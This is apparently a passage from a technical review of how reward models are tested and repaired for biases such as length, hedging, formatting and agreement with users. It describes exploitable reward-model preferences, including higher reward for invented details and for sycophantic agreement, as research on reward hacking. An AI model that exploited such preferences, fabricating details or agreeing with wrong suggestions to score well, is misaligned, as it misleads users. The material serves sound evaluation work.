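When the inputs to ten leading reward models were changed, accuracy fell substantially across all model types and sizes, in many cases to below 50%. Random errors could bring accuracy down only to 50%, so a lower figure means the change pushed the reward model towards the worse response. A reward model trained in the standard way lost 15.3 points on ordinary chat (from 93.6% to 78.3%) and 20.7 points on reasoning (from 86.6% to 65.9%). These averages include some contrived changes, such as putting the prompt in a simple letter-substitution code. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by only about 5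 points in both categories. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores reduced the drop on chat to 7.9 points, but its accuracy on the unchanged chat items was 90.5%, about 3 points below the standard model's.

In RewardBench's mathematics items, a reward model can identify the better response by format alone, because that response always puts its final answer in a box while the worse one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a model's accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%, which suggests that part of the original score had come from recognising the format.

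None of the 28 transformations isolates length. The closest appends an empty phrase, such as "and true is true", five times. But if both responses get the same extra words, a fixed bonus per word cancels out, so a reward model with a strong length bias would pass.

### Testing for a loss of confidence

A change to the input can make a reward model much less confident in its ranking of two responses without reversing that ranking. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss of confidence. For each pair, it uses the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate the predicted preference for the better response before and after the change. If this preference falls from 0.80 to 0.65, the loss is 0.15. The effect size is the mean loss over all pairs divided by the standard deviation of the losses.

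They then check whether chance could explain the loss. If the change had no effect, each pair would be as likely to gain a given amount of confidence as to lose it. They therefore give every loss a random sign, recalculate a test statistic based on the mean loss, and repeat this many times. If none of 999 random versions reaches the observed value, the p-value is 1/1,000. A reward model fails if the loss is statistically significant and exceeds a margin the user chose. Because testing ten changes creates ten chances of a false alarm, they also adjust the significance thresholds.

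Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models on RM-Bench, another benchmark of response pairs. On its chat items, replacing words with synonyms caused a significant loss for 20 models, and translation into another language caused one for 22. Extending the responses caused a significant loss for only four models, with effect sizes from 0.162 to 0.774. Losses were much less common in mathematics and programming than in chat and safety.

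The test can miss effects of length, so these results do not establish that length rarely matters. It is one-sided, flagging a loss of confidence but not a gain. Skywork-Llama-8B had an effect size of −0.382 for longer responses, the third-largest in the column by magnitude, but received no flag because its confidence had risen. The extension also turns a response into a "more detailed and structured version", which changes detail and layout along with length. If both responses double in length, a fixed bonus per doubling cancels out.

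The rise for Skywork-Llama-8B is compatible with its penalty on padded mathematics solutions. The mathematics test lengthened only the correct solution in each pair, while the chat test used other prompts and added structure. Neither result shows what the model would do if someone added only padding to one of two chat responses.

Zang and colleagues also tested how such losses relate to training results. They took five reward models with low losses and five with high ones, and used each to train two policies, one under ordinary conditions and one with perturbed prompts and responses. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers. When a reward model had a larger loss in the audit, the policy trained under perturbation tended to win less often (a rank correlation of −0.881). Choosing models from the two extremes tends to strengthen a correlation, and the training used the same kinds of perturbation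 as the audit. The experiment is therefore better evidence about training under perturbation than about training in general, and it doesn't isolate the effect of length.

### Biases that nobody has named

Each of these suites starts from a list of changes that people thought of, and the lists overlap. The five prompt changes in *Reward Auditor* (quotation marks, spaces around punctuation, invented usernames, invented links and typing errors) all have close counterparts in *reWordBench*, so a reward model that passes both has passed fewer independent tests than the combined total. Neither suite will detect a reward model's preference for something that is on neither list.

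Wang and colleagues tried to find such biases by having language models propose them. Their search, which they ran on Skywork-Llama-8B for 20 kinds of prompt, works as follows:

1. Sample responses from several language models and score them with the reward model.
2. Show the responses and scores to a language model, which proposes attributes that are more common in the high-scoring responses.
3. Add each attribute to some responses by rewriting, and measure the average change in reward.
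4. Have a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compare the versions with and without the attribute.
5. Keep the attributes that raise the reward most and please the judge least, have a language model suggest variations on them, and repeat from step 3.

An attribute counts as a bias if it raises the reward on average but wins fewer than half of the judge's comparisons. The search produced 17 candidates from seven of the 20 kinds of prompt. Ten of the candidates were statistically significant on fresh prompts for both the reward model and the judge.

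The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search reached it because one of the sampled responses happened to contain a typing error, which led the language model to propose spelling mistakes first. Those lowered the reward by 0.40, and repeated words lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spaces between words, raised it by 0.91, and triple spaces raised it by 0.41. The judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. A test suite written in advance would probably not have included this attribute.

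The search also found that the reward model favoured an unsourced quotation from a named official when users asked about plausible events that had never happened. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference, so they tested invented details of any kind. Adding them raised the reward by 2.52 on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap implies a 93% chance that the false version is preferred, but the judge preferred it in only 15.6% of comparisons.

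Some of the other biases are more debatable, such as suggesting that a user distressed by a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional, or briefly explaining a technical term in brackets. The method defines a bias as a disagreement between the reward model and a single judge, so the judge's preferences affect the results. The researchers removed candidates that people would find acceptable, but a few borderline cases remain.

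The search can propose only attributes that occur in some of the sampled responses, although later variations can go further, as the triple spaces did. When Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward model, the first round of proposals found them most reliably if a fair share of the responses had the attribute and a fair share did not. To keep the comparisons clean, the instructions discouraged attributes that require large changes and told the rewriters not to alter the overall length much. The search is therefore good at finding small, odd preferences but can't replace a padding test, since it can detect almost nothing about length.

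### Generating tests for a particular criterion

Tests of language models used as judges raise a related problem, because the right response to a change depends on what the judge is supposed to measure. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides a fixed library of tests that covers formatting, paraphrase and verbosity, among other things. None of the four judges they examined was reliable on all four benchmarks. But a fixed verbosity test needs one expected result, and the right result varies with the criterion. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) point out in *SANE* that additional relevant detail should lower a score for concision and raise a score for coverage if it supplies something important that was missing.

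SANE generates the tests instead. An AI agent starts with six general requirements, one of which is monotonicity. It reads a description of the judge's criterion with some examples, and works out which changes should raise, lower or preserve the score. For a judge of toxicity, it took a neutral text about a neighbourhood programme and added a sentence that belittles the residents without swearing. The expected relation is

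score(after) ≥ score(before) − ε,

where ε is a small allowance for random variation in the judge's scores. Other language models then check whether the proposed test fits the criterion, whether the new text really makes the intended change, and whether the expected relation applies to it.

Ludwick and Hsiao compared SANE with the fixed library on judges of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. SANE produced 108 distinct tests that fitted their criterion, and the library produced seven. After checks on the generated texts, 31 of SANE's 77 remaining groups of test cases exposed at least one fault, as did 10 of the library's 21. These rates are similar, so SANE's advantage comes from the number and variety of its tests. SANE found faults in all five judges, while the library found none in the professionalism or toxicity judges.

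The checks matter because, even among SANE's suitable tests, only 71% of the generated cases made the intended change. Without the checks, the others could have been counted as faults in the judge. Some errors probably remain, since the checkers are also language models. The results on faithfulness have some outside support. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 language models by how often they passed each set of tests, and compared these rankings with one based on human labels. The rank correlation was 0.852 for SANE's tests and 0.100 for the library's.

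Applying SANE to a reward model would take an extra step, because a judge usually has a written criterion, while a typical reward model learns from comparisons and has none. The developer would first have to decide how to weigh concision against coverage, which determines whether a change in reward with length is a fault.

### Tests with three or more levels

Most of these tests compare only two versions of a response, too few for a shape test. The hedging order has four levels, but it combines two attributes, correctness and hedging, with two levels each. Fein and colleagues come closer with a test that adds "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to an answer. They correlated the label each reward model preferred with whether the model had identified the correct answer. The correlation ranged from 0.001 for the DeBERTa model to 0.350 for Skywork-Llama-8B. These correlations measure how well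 the preferred confidence matches accuracy, but not how reward changes across the three labels.

Graded tests exist for systems other than reward models. *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026) degrades images of power lines in steps and calculates the rank correlation between severity and the average drop in a judge's score. A correlation near 1 shows that the drops grow with severity, but not how much they grow at each step. Drops of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give the same rank correlation as drops of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Because the measure uses averages, it can also hide individual images whose scores rose as the degradation got worse.

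*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) varies the training data instead of the responses. It swaps the chosen and rejected labels in increasing shares of Anthropic's comparisons, from 0% to 50%, and trains reward models on the results. The correlation between reward and length was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.39 with half of them swapped. At 50%, the labels carry no information about which response is better, so they can't have taught the model to prefer long ones. This suggests that a length preference can also come from the underlying language model or the training process, although random labels can push a model either way by chance. The two figures are different kinds of correlation coefficient, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

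No published test of reward models that score text seems to plant one, two and three errors in the same answer, or pad it to several set lengths, and measure the reward at each step. This makes the overcorrection in current models harder to correct. The padding test has only two lengths, averaging 171 and 477 words, so the penalty could grow steadily between them or begin only after 400 words. Raising the reward for every extra word would fix a steady penalty, but if the penalty begins only after 400 words, it would create a new length bias in shorter answers.

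## Evidence from inside the reward model

The padding test shows that a reward model scores longer solutions lower, but not what inside the model responds to the padding. Researchers can look for it in the model's activations at the end of the response, a vector h of typically several thousand numbers, which the final linear layer turns into the score:

r = w·h + b.

Here w is a fixed list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The term w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. If padded answers differ from concise ones mainly by a shift along one direction in activation space, a researcher can measure how the reward changes along that direction, or remove the direction from the activations.

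### Slopes along a direction

Nadaf (2026) used *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the internals of reward models, to measure such changes for six attributes in two models. These were ArmoRM and an older relative of the Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested. For each attribute, the library averages the difference in activations between paired texts with more and less of it, then scales the result to length one to get a direction v. Nadaf then added αv to a response's activations at six strengths α between −2 and 2, and fitted a line to the change in reward. The table also gives the cosine between v and w, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

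| Direction | Skywork: cosine with w | Skywork: slope | Skywork: slope ÷ cosine | ArmoRM: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | +1.002 | 2.95 | +0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | +0.911 | 2.82 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | +0.847 | 2.92 | +0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | +0.825 | 2.87 | +0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | +0.766 | 2.93 | +0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | +0.711 | 2.90 | +0.0063 |

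At face value, Skywork pays slightly more for verbosity than for helpfulness, and most for agreement, while ArmoRM hardly responds to anything.

ArmoRM's slopes are close to zero largely because its rewards are on a much smaller scale. On pairs that test helpfulness, its scores for the better and worse responses differed by about 0.08, compared with 6.4 for Skywork. One step along the helpfulness direction changes the reward by about 10% of a typical gap for ArmoRM and 13% for Skywork. Some difference remains, since ArmoRM's cosines, which don't depend on scale, are at most 0.080. But ArmoRM mixes 19 separate scores in proportions that vary with the prompt, so it has no single w, and Nadaf used the average of the 19.

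### Why the lines are straight

Skywork's rewards lie almost exactly on straight lines, which Nadaf takes as a strong sign that the model represents agreement as a linear direction. However, the library by default adds the vector at the final layer, just before the linear read-out, where

r(h + αv) − r(h) = α(w·v).

This is a straight line for any v, including one chosen at random. Its slope is the length of w times the cosine, so slope divided by cosine should be the same for every attribute. In the table, this ratio ranges from 2.82 to 2.95, probably because the model rescales its activations before the read-out. The curves therefore give almost no information beyond the cosines.

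Even the sign of a slope comes from the texts used to find the direction. Let d be the average difference in activations before scaling. Because the read-out is linear, w·d is the average difference in reward between the two kinds of text, so, apart from the rescaling,

slope = (average difference in reward) / (length of d).

The positive slope for verbosity means that the wordier texts in those pairs scored higher on average, so scoring the pairs directly would give the same sign. In a separate test of only three pairs, with the same content at three to four times the length, Skywork gave the longer version a lower score on average. The conflict is between results on two small sets of texts, not between the model's internal state and its behaviour.

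Adding the vector at an earlier layer would be more informative, because the later layers could then amplify it, cancel it or turn it into something else. A direction at the final layer can show what the read-out uses but not how the model computed it, and another of Nadaf's experiments suggests how much that leaves out. For one pair of responses, Nadaf calculated how much each of the model's 64 components contributed to the reward gap, then replaced each component's output with its output on the worse response. The last layers contributed most, but replacing the first layers' outputs changed the reward most. Over three such pairs, the rank correlation between a component's contribution and the effect of replacing it averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM.

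### From a direction to the text

The directions also may not isolate their attributes. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, so a reward model that favours one should disfavour the other. Yet Skywork's slopes are clearly positive for both, and ArmoRM's are equal. Perhaps the texts with more of an attribute were also fuller or better written, so the directions share a component that has little to do with any of the attributes.

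Moving activations along a direction also differs from editing a response. Adding 100 words changes the activations in many directions at once, and there may be no text that produces the activations h + 2v. Converting a slope of +0.911 per step into reward per word would also require measuring how many steps the activations move when a text gets longer.

Liu and colleagues tested more directly how well internal coordinates match the text. They trained a small network to assign one coordinate to each of seven attributes, using both natural differences between responses, such as word counts, and controlled rewrites. On new data, the coordinates correlated with the measured attributes at 0.55 on average. When the network was trained without the natural differences, the coordinates still moved the right way for nearly all rewrites, but the correlation fell to 0.17. A coordinate can therefore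 respond correctly to controlled rewrites and still measure the attribute poorly in ordinary responses.

A direction that represents an attribute may also be the wrong one to edit. Liu and colleagues first adjusted the read-out weights along the vectors their network used to reconstruct activations from the coordinates. This raised accuracy on three bias benchmarks by only about half a point. When they instead used the directions in which activations varied with each coordinate across real responses, accuracy rose by 6.0 to 15.7 points.

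### Removing the padding direction

Fein and colleagues used a direction to repair the length penalties and preferences that their padding test had found. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the reward model on padded and concise correct answers to the same mathematics questions, and record the final-layer activations at the end of each answer, before the read-out.
2. Subtract the average for the concise answers from the average for the padded ones, and scale the result to length one. Call this direction p.
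3. For any new response, measure how far its activations extend along p, and remove that part: h′ = h − (p·h)p.
4. Compute the reward from h′ instead of h.

The formula in the third step is a projection. It leaves everything at right angles to p unchanged. With a linear read-out, the new reward is

r′ = r − (w·p)(p·h).

The repair lowers the reward of responses that extend far along p if the model favours padding (w·p is positive), and raises it if the model penalises padding (w·p is negative). The same procedure therefore corrects either kind of length bias, and the developer doesn't have to choose a penalty per word. For the answers that define p, the average reward gap between padded and concise versions becomes zero by construction, so only other comparisons can show whether the repair works.

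The table shows how often each reward model scored the padded correct solution above an incorrect one. The last column shows how much difference padding still made after the repair.

| Reward model | Before | After | Remaining effect of padding, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7% | 46.6% | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5% | 75.9% | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0% | 81.4% | −3.1 |
| AllenAI | 56.2% | 75.5% | −6.4 |
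| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7% | 69.8% | −5.5 |

Removing p hardly changed the four newer models' accuracy on concise solutions. This helps answer whether the padded solutions lost reward because their reasoning was worse, which the padding test left open. If p had mainly carried information about sound reasoning, removing it should also have made correct and incorrect concise solutions harder to tell apart. For the AllenAI model, at least, most of the penalty seems to have been separate from correctness. Skywork-Llama-8B kept most of its penalty, so a single direction didn't account for it.

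### Effects on other prompts

On RewardBench 2, the repair lowered the DeBERTa model's correlation between reward and length from 0.611 to 0.067. This is the most striking result, but the model barely distinguishes good responses from bad ones on this benchmark, with average rewards of 0.514 for the better responses and 0.509 for the worse ones. For the other four models the correlation rose slightly, as expected when a repair removes a penalty on length.

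Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count this as no significant harm, but their test allowed a loss of up to five points. The two stronger Skywork models lost nothing, while the AllenAI model lost 1.9 points.

For AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts, the researchers built a new direction from the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each prompt. This direction may also include other differences between long and short responses, such as how much information they contain. Removing it reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04. The repaired models' best-of-64 choices had length-controlled win rates of 51.5% to 54.4% against the original models' choices, except for the AllenAI model's, which had a win rate of 46.2% even though that model's correlation also moved closer to zero, from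 −0.061 to −0.011.

On school mathematics, average best-of-64 accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all the gain came from the DeBERTa model, which went from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other models changed by at most 0.2 points. Their rewards had almost no correlation with length among responses to the same question, so the repair had little to correct.

None of these measurements shows what happens to other attributes. *Reward Bias Substitution*, a later re-evaluation, identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features a length correction is most likely to affect.

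### Why removing agreement fails

Fein and colleagues tried the same repair on agreement with the user. They built a direction from answers that repeat the user's suggestion and answers that don't, then removed it. On questions that the AllenAI model had answered wrongly by itself, it accepted a correct suggestion 70% to 96% of the time before the repair, depending on the question set, and 20% to 37% of the time after. On questions it had answered correctly, it accepted a wrong suggestion less often on three of the four sets, by 3 to 14 percentage points, but more often on mathematics, where the rate rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

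The projection formula explains much of the problem, because the repair changes the reward according to p·h, and p captures agreement whether or not the user is right. For the repair to remove only harmful agreement, the model's activations would have to separate agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a correct one. The researchers trained linear classifiers to make this distinction, which scored between 0.49 and 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that distinguished padded from concise answers scored between 0.84 and 1.00, but their scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.77 after the researchers removed one direction.

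Some loss of helpful agreement is hard to avoid, since a reward model that doesn't encode the correct answer can't distinguish a correct suggestion from a wrong one. But this repair removed a great deal of helpful agreement, while its reduction in harmful agreement was small and unreliable.

Removing a direction from earlier layers can do wider damage. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, compared responses with and without Markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold type. At each of several early layers, they subtracted the average difference in activations between the two versions. Across six reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 66.5–70.5% to 47.6–59.5%. They attribute this to the direction containing information about both format and quality. The subtraction also overcorrected for formatting in two models. One Skywork model's accuracy rose from 47.3% to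 81.5% when the worse response had more formatting, but fell from 88.9% to 20.8% when the better response did.

Sun and colleagues had more success with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Switching off the ten features most closely tied to Markdown raised accuracy by 7.3 points on average when formatting favoured the worse response, and lowered it by 5.1 when it favoured the better one. Accuracy changed by only about one point when both responses had the same formatting. The comparison doesn't prove that sparse features are necessary, because the simpler method subtracted the same vector from every response, whereas Fein and colleagues removed only as much of the direction as each response contained.

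### What removal can uncover

Results on hedging give the best case for looking inside a reward model. In the tests on text, Skywork-Llama-8B nearly always scored a direct correct answer above a hedged one, whether or not it could identify the correct answer. After Fein and colleagues removed a hedging direction, it scored the direct version higher 59% to 74% of the time on questions it had got right, but only 23% to 51% of the time on questions it had got wrong. The model already had some information about which questions it could answer correctly, but a large, nearly uniform penalty on hedging had hidden it.

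The direction also seems to capture hedging outside the question sets. Fein and colleagues found 257 cases on RewardBench 2 where removing the direction changed which response a reward model preferred. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses 3.29 out of 10 for expressed uncertainty, compared with 2.40 for the previously preferred ones.

Much of the fault may lie in how the read-out uses information the reward model already has, rather than in a lack of training data on when hedging is appropriate, as scores alone would suggest. This changes which remedy a developer would choose. But removing too much of a direction from the activations can destroy that information. When Fein and colleagues removed directions for stated confidence ("low", "medium" or "high"), the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness rose from 0.182 to 0.386 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but fell from 0.350 to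 0.129 for Skywork-Llama-8B. When they removed only half of each component, the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B was 0.353. The researchers could not determine the right amount to remove from the activations alone, so they had to test the repaired models on answers.

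## Building monotonicity into a reward model

A developer who edits a finished reward model can't know in advance whether the edit will remove a fault or create one. Developers can instead restrict the model before training, so that increasing a given input can move the output only in a chosen direction. Statisticians have long done this with models that take numerical tables as input, where the guarantee is exact. The guarantee is much weaker for reward models because their input is text.

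### Removing reversals from a prediction model

Wang and Gupta's bar-exam network rated some law students lower for having better grades. It also rated a student with a grade average of 2.5 higher for scoring 10 on the entrance test than for scoring 15. Although the network had 19,064 training examples for only two inputs, some combinations of grades and test scores were rare, and it probably fitted noise there. Gradient-boosted trees, another popular kind of model, made similar errors.

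The constrained model is a sum of two curves,

f = c₁(grades) + c₂(test score).

Each curve consists of straight segments between 20 points, and training sets the heights of the points. The constraint is that no point may be lower than the one to its left. If a training step breaks this rule, the algorithm moves the points to the nearest arrangement that satisfies it, a procedure called projection. Without the rule, the same sum of curves also penalised some students for higher grades. On fresh data, the constrained model was more accurate than both the unconstrained curves and the neural network, by about four students out of 5,400.

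A reversal can also reflect a true pattern in the data rather than noise. Wang and Gupta imagine a large university that gives every student a 2.7 GPA. Its graduates would include excellent students, so a 2.7 might predict success better than a 3.0 does. The constraint would then override that pattern, and accuracy could suffer.

In Wang and Gupta's experiment on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card users, an unconstrained model predicted a lower risk of default for people five or six months behind on their bills than for people two or three months behind. Only 122 people in the training data were three or more months behind. With two inputs, a monotonicity constraint removed the reversal without lowering accuracy. With 24 inputs and six constraints, test accuracy fell from 82.02% to 80.86%. Wang and Gupta attribute the drop to chance, because accuracy on the training data hardly changed.

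### Why averages can still go the wrong way

A monotonicity constraint compares cases that are alike in every other input. It doesn't control averages over groups that differ in other ways. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

| | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 1 | 3 |
| Accurate | 2 | 4 |

Suppose a reward model scores short responses 1 if they are inaccurate and 2 if they are accurate, and long responses 3 if they are inaccurate and 4 if they are accurate. Accuracy adds 1 at either length, so the model is monotonic in accuracy. But if 80% of the accurate responses are short and 80% of the inaccurate ones are long, the accurate responses average 2.4 and the inaccurate ones 2.6. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every group reverses when the groups are merged.

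Wang and Gupta prove a limit on how far the averages can reverse. Let x stand for the other inputs, here length, and suppose that no value of x is more than C times as common among the inaccurate responses as among the accurate ones. If the model is monotonic in accuracy and its scores are never negative, then

average score of inaccurate responses ≤ C × average score of accurate responses.

The first step of the proof is to make every inaccurate response accurate while keeping x unchanged. By monotonicity, this can't lower the average. The second step is to change the mix of x to match that of the accurate responses, which alters the average by a factor of at most C.

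In the example, long responses make up 80% of the inaccurate group and 20% of the accurate one, so C is 4 and the limit is 9.6. No response scores above 4, so the limit is useless here. It becomes informative only when C is close to 1, that is, when accurate and inaccurate responses have nearly the same mix of lengths. The limit also suits reward models badly because their scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every reward changes no preference but raises the permitted reversal, which is (C − 1) times the average score of the accurate responses.

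The converse also fails, because a model can have group averages in the right order and still contain arbitrarily large reversals for individual cases.

### Guarantees and encouragements

A neural network can be monotonic by construction if its weights are never negative. Each unit computes

φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where φ is the activation function. If every w is at least zero and φ never falls, then raising an input can't lower the unit's output. The next layer receives inputs that have risen or stayed the same, and the argument repeats up to the final score. The guarantee holds for every possible input, including ones unlike anything in the training data.

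Quan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *MERIT*, used such a network to rank hotels on the Chinese travel site Fliggy. They wanted hotel owners to know that better quality would never lower a hotel's ranking score. Their model predicts clicks and bookings with two parts,

prediction = φ(context, quality) + ψ(context),

where φ now stands for a whole network with non-negative weights and ψ for an ordinary one. The unconstrained part can learn anything it likes about the customer and the search, but it never receives the quality measures, so it can't cancel their effect.

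Non-negative weights can prevent a network from learning diminishing returns as well as reversals. The most common activation, the rectified linear unit, passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With this activation and non-negative weights, the network's slope in any input can stay the same or grow as that input increases, but never shrink. Such a network couldn't learn that a fifth worked example adds less than the first. For a curve that levels off, the designer needs activations that flatten out at high values, or another kind of model.

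Lattice models are more flexible. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Set Functions*, describe a design that passes each input through its own curve of straight segments and then combines the results in lattices, which are look-up tables with interpolation between the entries. A lattice with two inputs between 0 and 1, say accuracy a and detail d, stores a value at each of the four corners. With θ₁₀ for the value at a = 1 and d = 0, and so on, the slope of the output in a is

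(1 − d)(θ₁₀ − θ₀₀) + d(θ₁₁ − θ₀₁).

This is never negative if θ₁₀ ≥ θ₀₀ and θ₁₁ ≥ θ₀₁, so checking these two inequalities is enough for the whole square. The lattice can also let accuracy matter more in detailed answers than in brief ones. The main drawback is that the number of corners doubles with each added input, so a single lattice over 19 attributes would have 524,288 corners.

Cotter and colleagues used this design to predict a luxury company's sales from customer reviews. They required predicted sales to rise with star ratings and with the number of reviews, but did not constrain the effect of a review's word count. The model learned to treat all reviews under 25 words as equally short and all reviews over 50 words as equally long, with a linear rise in between. Its average error on later products was 7,502, against 8,323 for an unconstrained network that had fitted the training data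 far better. Overfitting was a serious risk with about 160 training products, and the constraints probably helped limit it, but the two models also differed in other ways.

A designer can instead leave the network unrestricted and add a penalty to the loss, such as

λ × average of max(0, −slope)²,

where the slope is that of the output in the attribute of interest. The penalty is zero wherever the output rises and positive wherever it falls. Quan and colleagues distinguish methods of this kind from those that restrict the network's structure. A penalty only encourages monotonicity. Training can accept a small reversal in exchange for a better fit, and the average covers only the points at which the algorithm measures the slope. A network can pass at all of those and still fall somewhere between them.

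### Scoring attributes first and combining them afterwards

Wang and Gupta note that their method does not apply directly to inputs without an order, such as photographs or voice signals. Text has the same problem because a reward model receives a sequence of tokens, none of which is a measure of helpfulness whose weight a designer could restrict.

Two-stage reward models get round this by creating the missing inputs. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, gives a clear account of the design. People or language models rate responses on several attributes, and the reward model learns to predict each rating. A second stage combines the predictions into one number,

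R = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + … ,

where a₁ is the predicted score for the first attribute and g₁ is its weight. The developer can fix the weights or train a small network, the gating network, to choose them. If no weight is negative, R can't fall when a predicted score rises and the others stay the same.

Dorka's own model predicts a range of possible scores for each attribute, to reflect disagreement between raters, and combines the ranges with the same kind of weights. The guarantee still holds because raising any point in an attribute's range can't lower the matching point in the combined range.

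ArmoRM is the best-known model with a gating network. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* and built it from a Llama 3 reward model with 8 billion parameters. They froze the language model and trained a linear layer on eight datasets to predict 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness, safety and code readability. The gating network assigns these ratings weights that are never negative and add up to 1. It can give most of the weight to safety when a request might lead to a dangerous answer, and to helpfulness when the request is a mathematics question.

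The monotonicity guarantee depends on the gating network taking only the prompt as input. Two responses to the same prompt then get identical weights, so the one with higher predicted scores gets a higher reward. If the network also took the response as input, a small improvement in the text could shift weight from a high-scoring attribute to a low-scoring one, and the reward could fall even though every predicted score had risen.

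### What to do about verbosity

Non-negative weights don't remove length bias. Most of ArmoRM's predicted scores correlated strongly with its predicted verbosity, and its developers recognised that any non-negative combination would inherit the bias. They therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score v from each of the others:

aᵢ′ = aᵢ − λᵢv.

They chose each λᵢ so that the adjusted score had zero rank correlation with verbosity over the responses in UltraFeedback. The gating network then combines the adjusted scores. Written in terms of the original scores, the reward is

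R = Σ gᵢaᵢ − v·Σ gᵢλᵢ.

The reward still rises with each attribute, but it now falls as predicted verbosity rises, provided the λs are positive. They should be positive for scores that correlate positively with verbosity.

If helpfulness and correctness each have a weight of 0.5 for a given prompt, and their λ values are 0.4 and 0.2, the total coefficient on verbosity is −0.3. ArmoRM puts every rating on a scale from 0 to 1, so padding that adds one point on the original five-point verbosity scale raises v by 0.25, and the correction lowers the reward by 0.075. If the same padding wrongly raises predicted helpfulness by 0.10 and predicted correctness by 0.05, these errors add 0.075 to the reward and the correction cancels them exactly. If the padding doesn't change either prediction, the correction becomes a penalty on length.

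Which of these happens depends on why the scores correlated with verbosity. Like subtracting a length curve from the reward, the correction assumes that wordy responses are on average no better. It guarantees only that each adjusted score is uncorrelated with verbosity over one dataset. A weighted sum of the scores may still correlate with verbosity if the weights change from prompt to prompt, and the correlations could be quite different for responses from a newly trained policy.

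ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its frozen language model. Much of the gain came from the hardest chat category, where accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. The shorter response is usually the right one in the hardest category, so a verbosity penalty would raise accuracy there even if it were too strong. The score therefore doesn't show whether the length bias was corrected or reversed.

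NVIDIA's reward models use fixed weights. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had at least three people rate each of 21,362 responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes, then trained models to predict the ratings. They published these weights:

| Attribute | 70-billion-parameter model | 340-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model, when training policies |
|---|---|---|---|
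| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 | not used |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 | not used |

An example from the instructions to raters shows how the weights work. The question is whether a paragraph contains any religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity. The answer "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets 3 for helpfulness, 1 for complexity and 2 for verbosity, with the other ratings unchanged. A 70-billion-parameter model that predicted these ratings perfectly would score the short answer 7.6 and the long one 6.7. The long answer loses 0.8 for verbosity and 0.65 for lower helpfulness, and gains 0.55 for more complex language.

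The signs of the weights reflect a choice about what counts as good, and some are debatable. Complexity means sophisticated vocabulary, which many readers would call a matter of style. The instructions tell raters to mark a response as verbose whether its length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail". NVIDIA's *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM*, the model's documentation, defines verbosity as the amount of detail relative to what the prompt asks for. A constant negative weight therefore penalises useful detail at the same rate as filler, unless the other scores make up for it.

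The weights also came from a search for the best results on RewardBench, which favours short responses, so the search would probably have found a negative weight on verbosity even if raters were indifferent to it. The human ratings give little support for a negative weight, since helpfulness correlated slightly positively with both verbosity (+0.06) and length in characters (+0.08). The effect of verbosity could still be negative with correctness and the other attributes held fixed.

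Later work at NVIDIA weakened the accuracy argument for separate attributes. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained one model on all five ratings and another on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness model scored 93.0 on RewardBench, while the five-attribute model scored 92.4. The five-attribute model did better only in the hard chat category (85.5% against 84.2%), where a verbosity penalty is most useful. With a single score, the developer doesn't have to choose weights, but also has no separate attributes whose direction can be constrained.

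### When the right direction depends on another attribute

Fixed signs can't express every sensible preference. A helpful answer to a dangerous request is worse than an unhelpful one, so the reward should rise with helpfulness only if the response is safe. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, a method for training models to reason about safety, built this into a formula. With helpfulness H and safety S each between −1 and 1, and S positive for safe responses, the reward is

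R = S·H + 2S.

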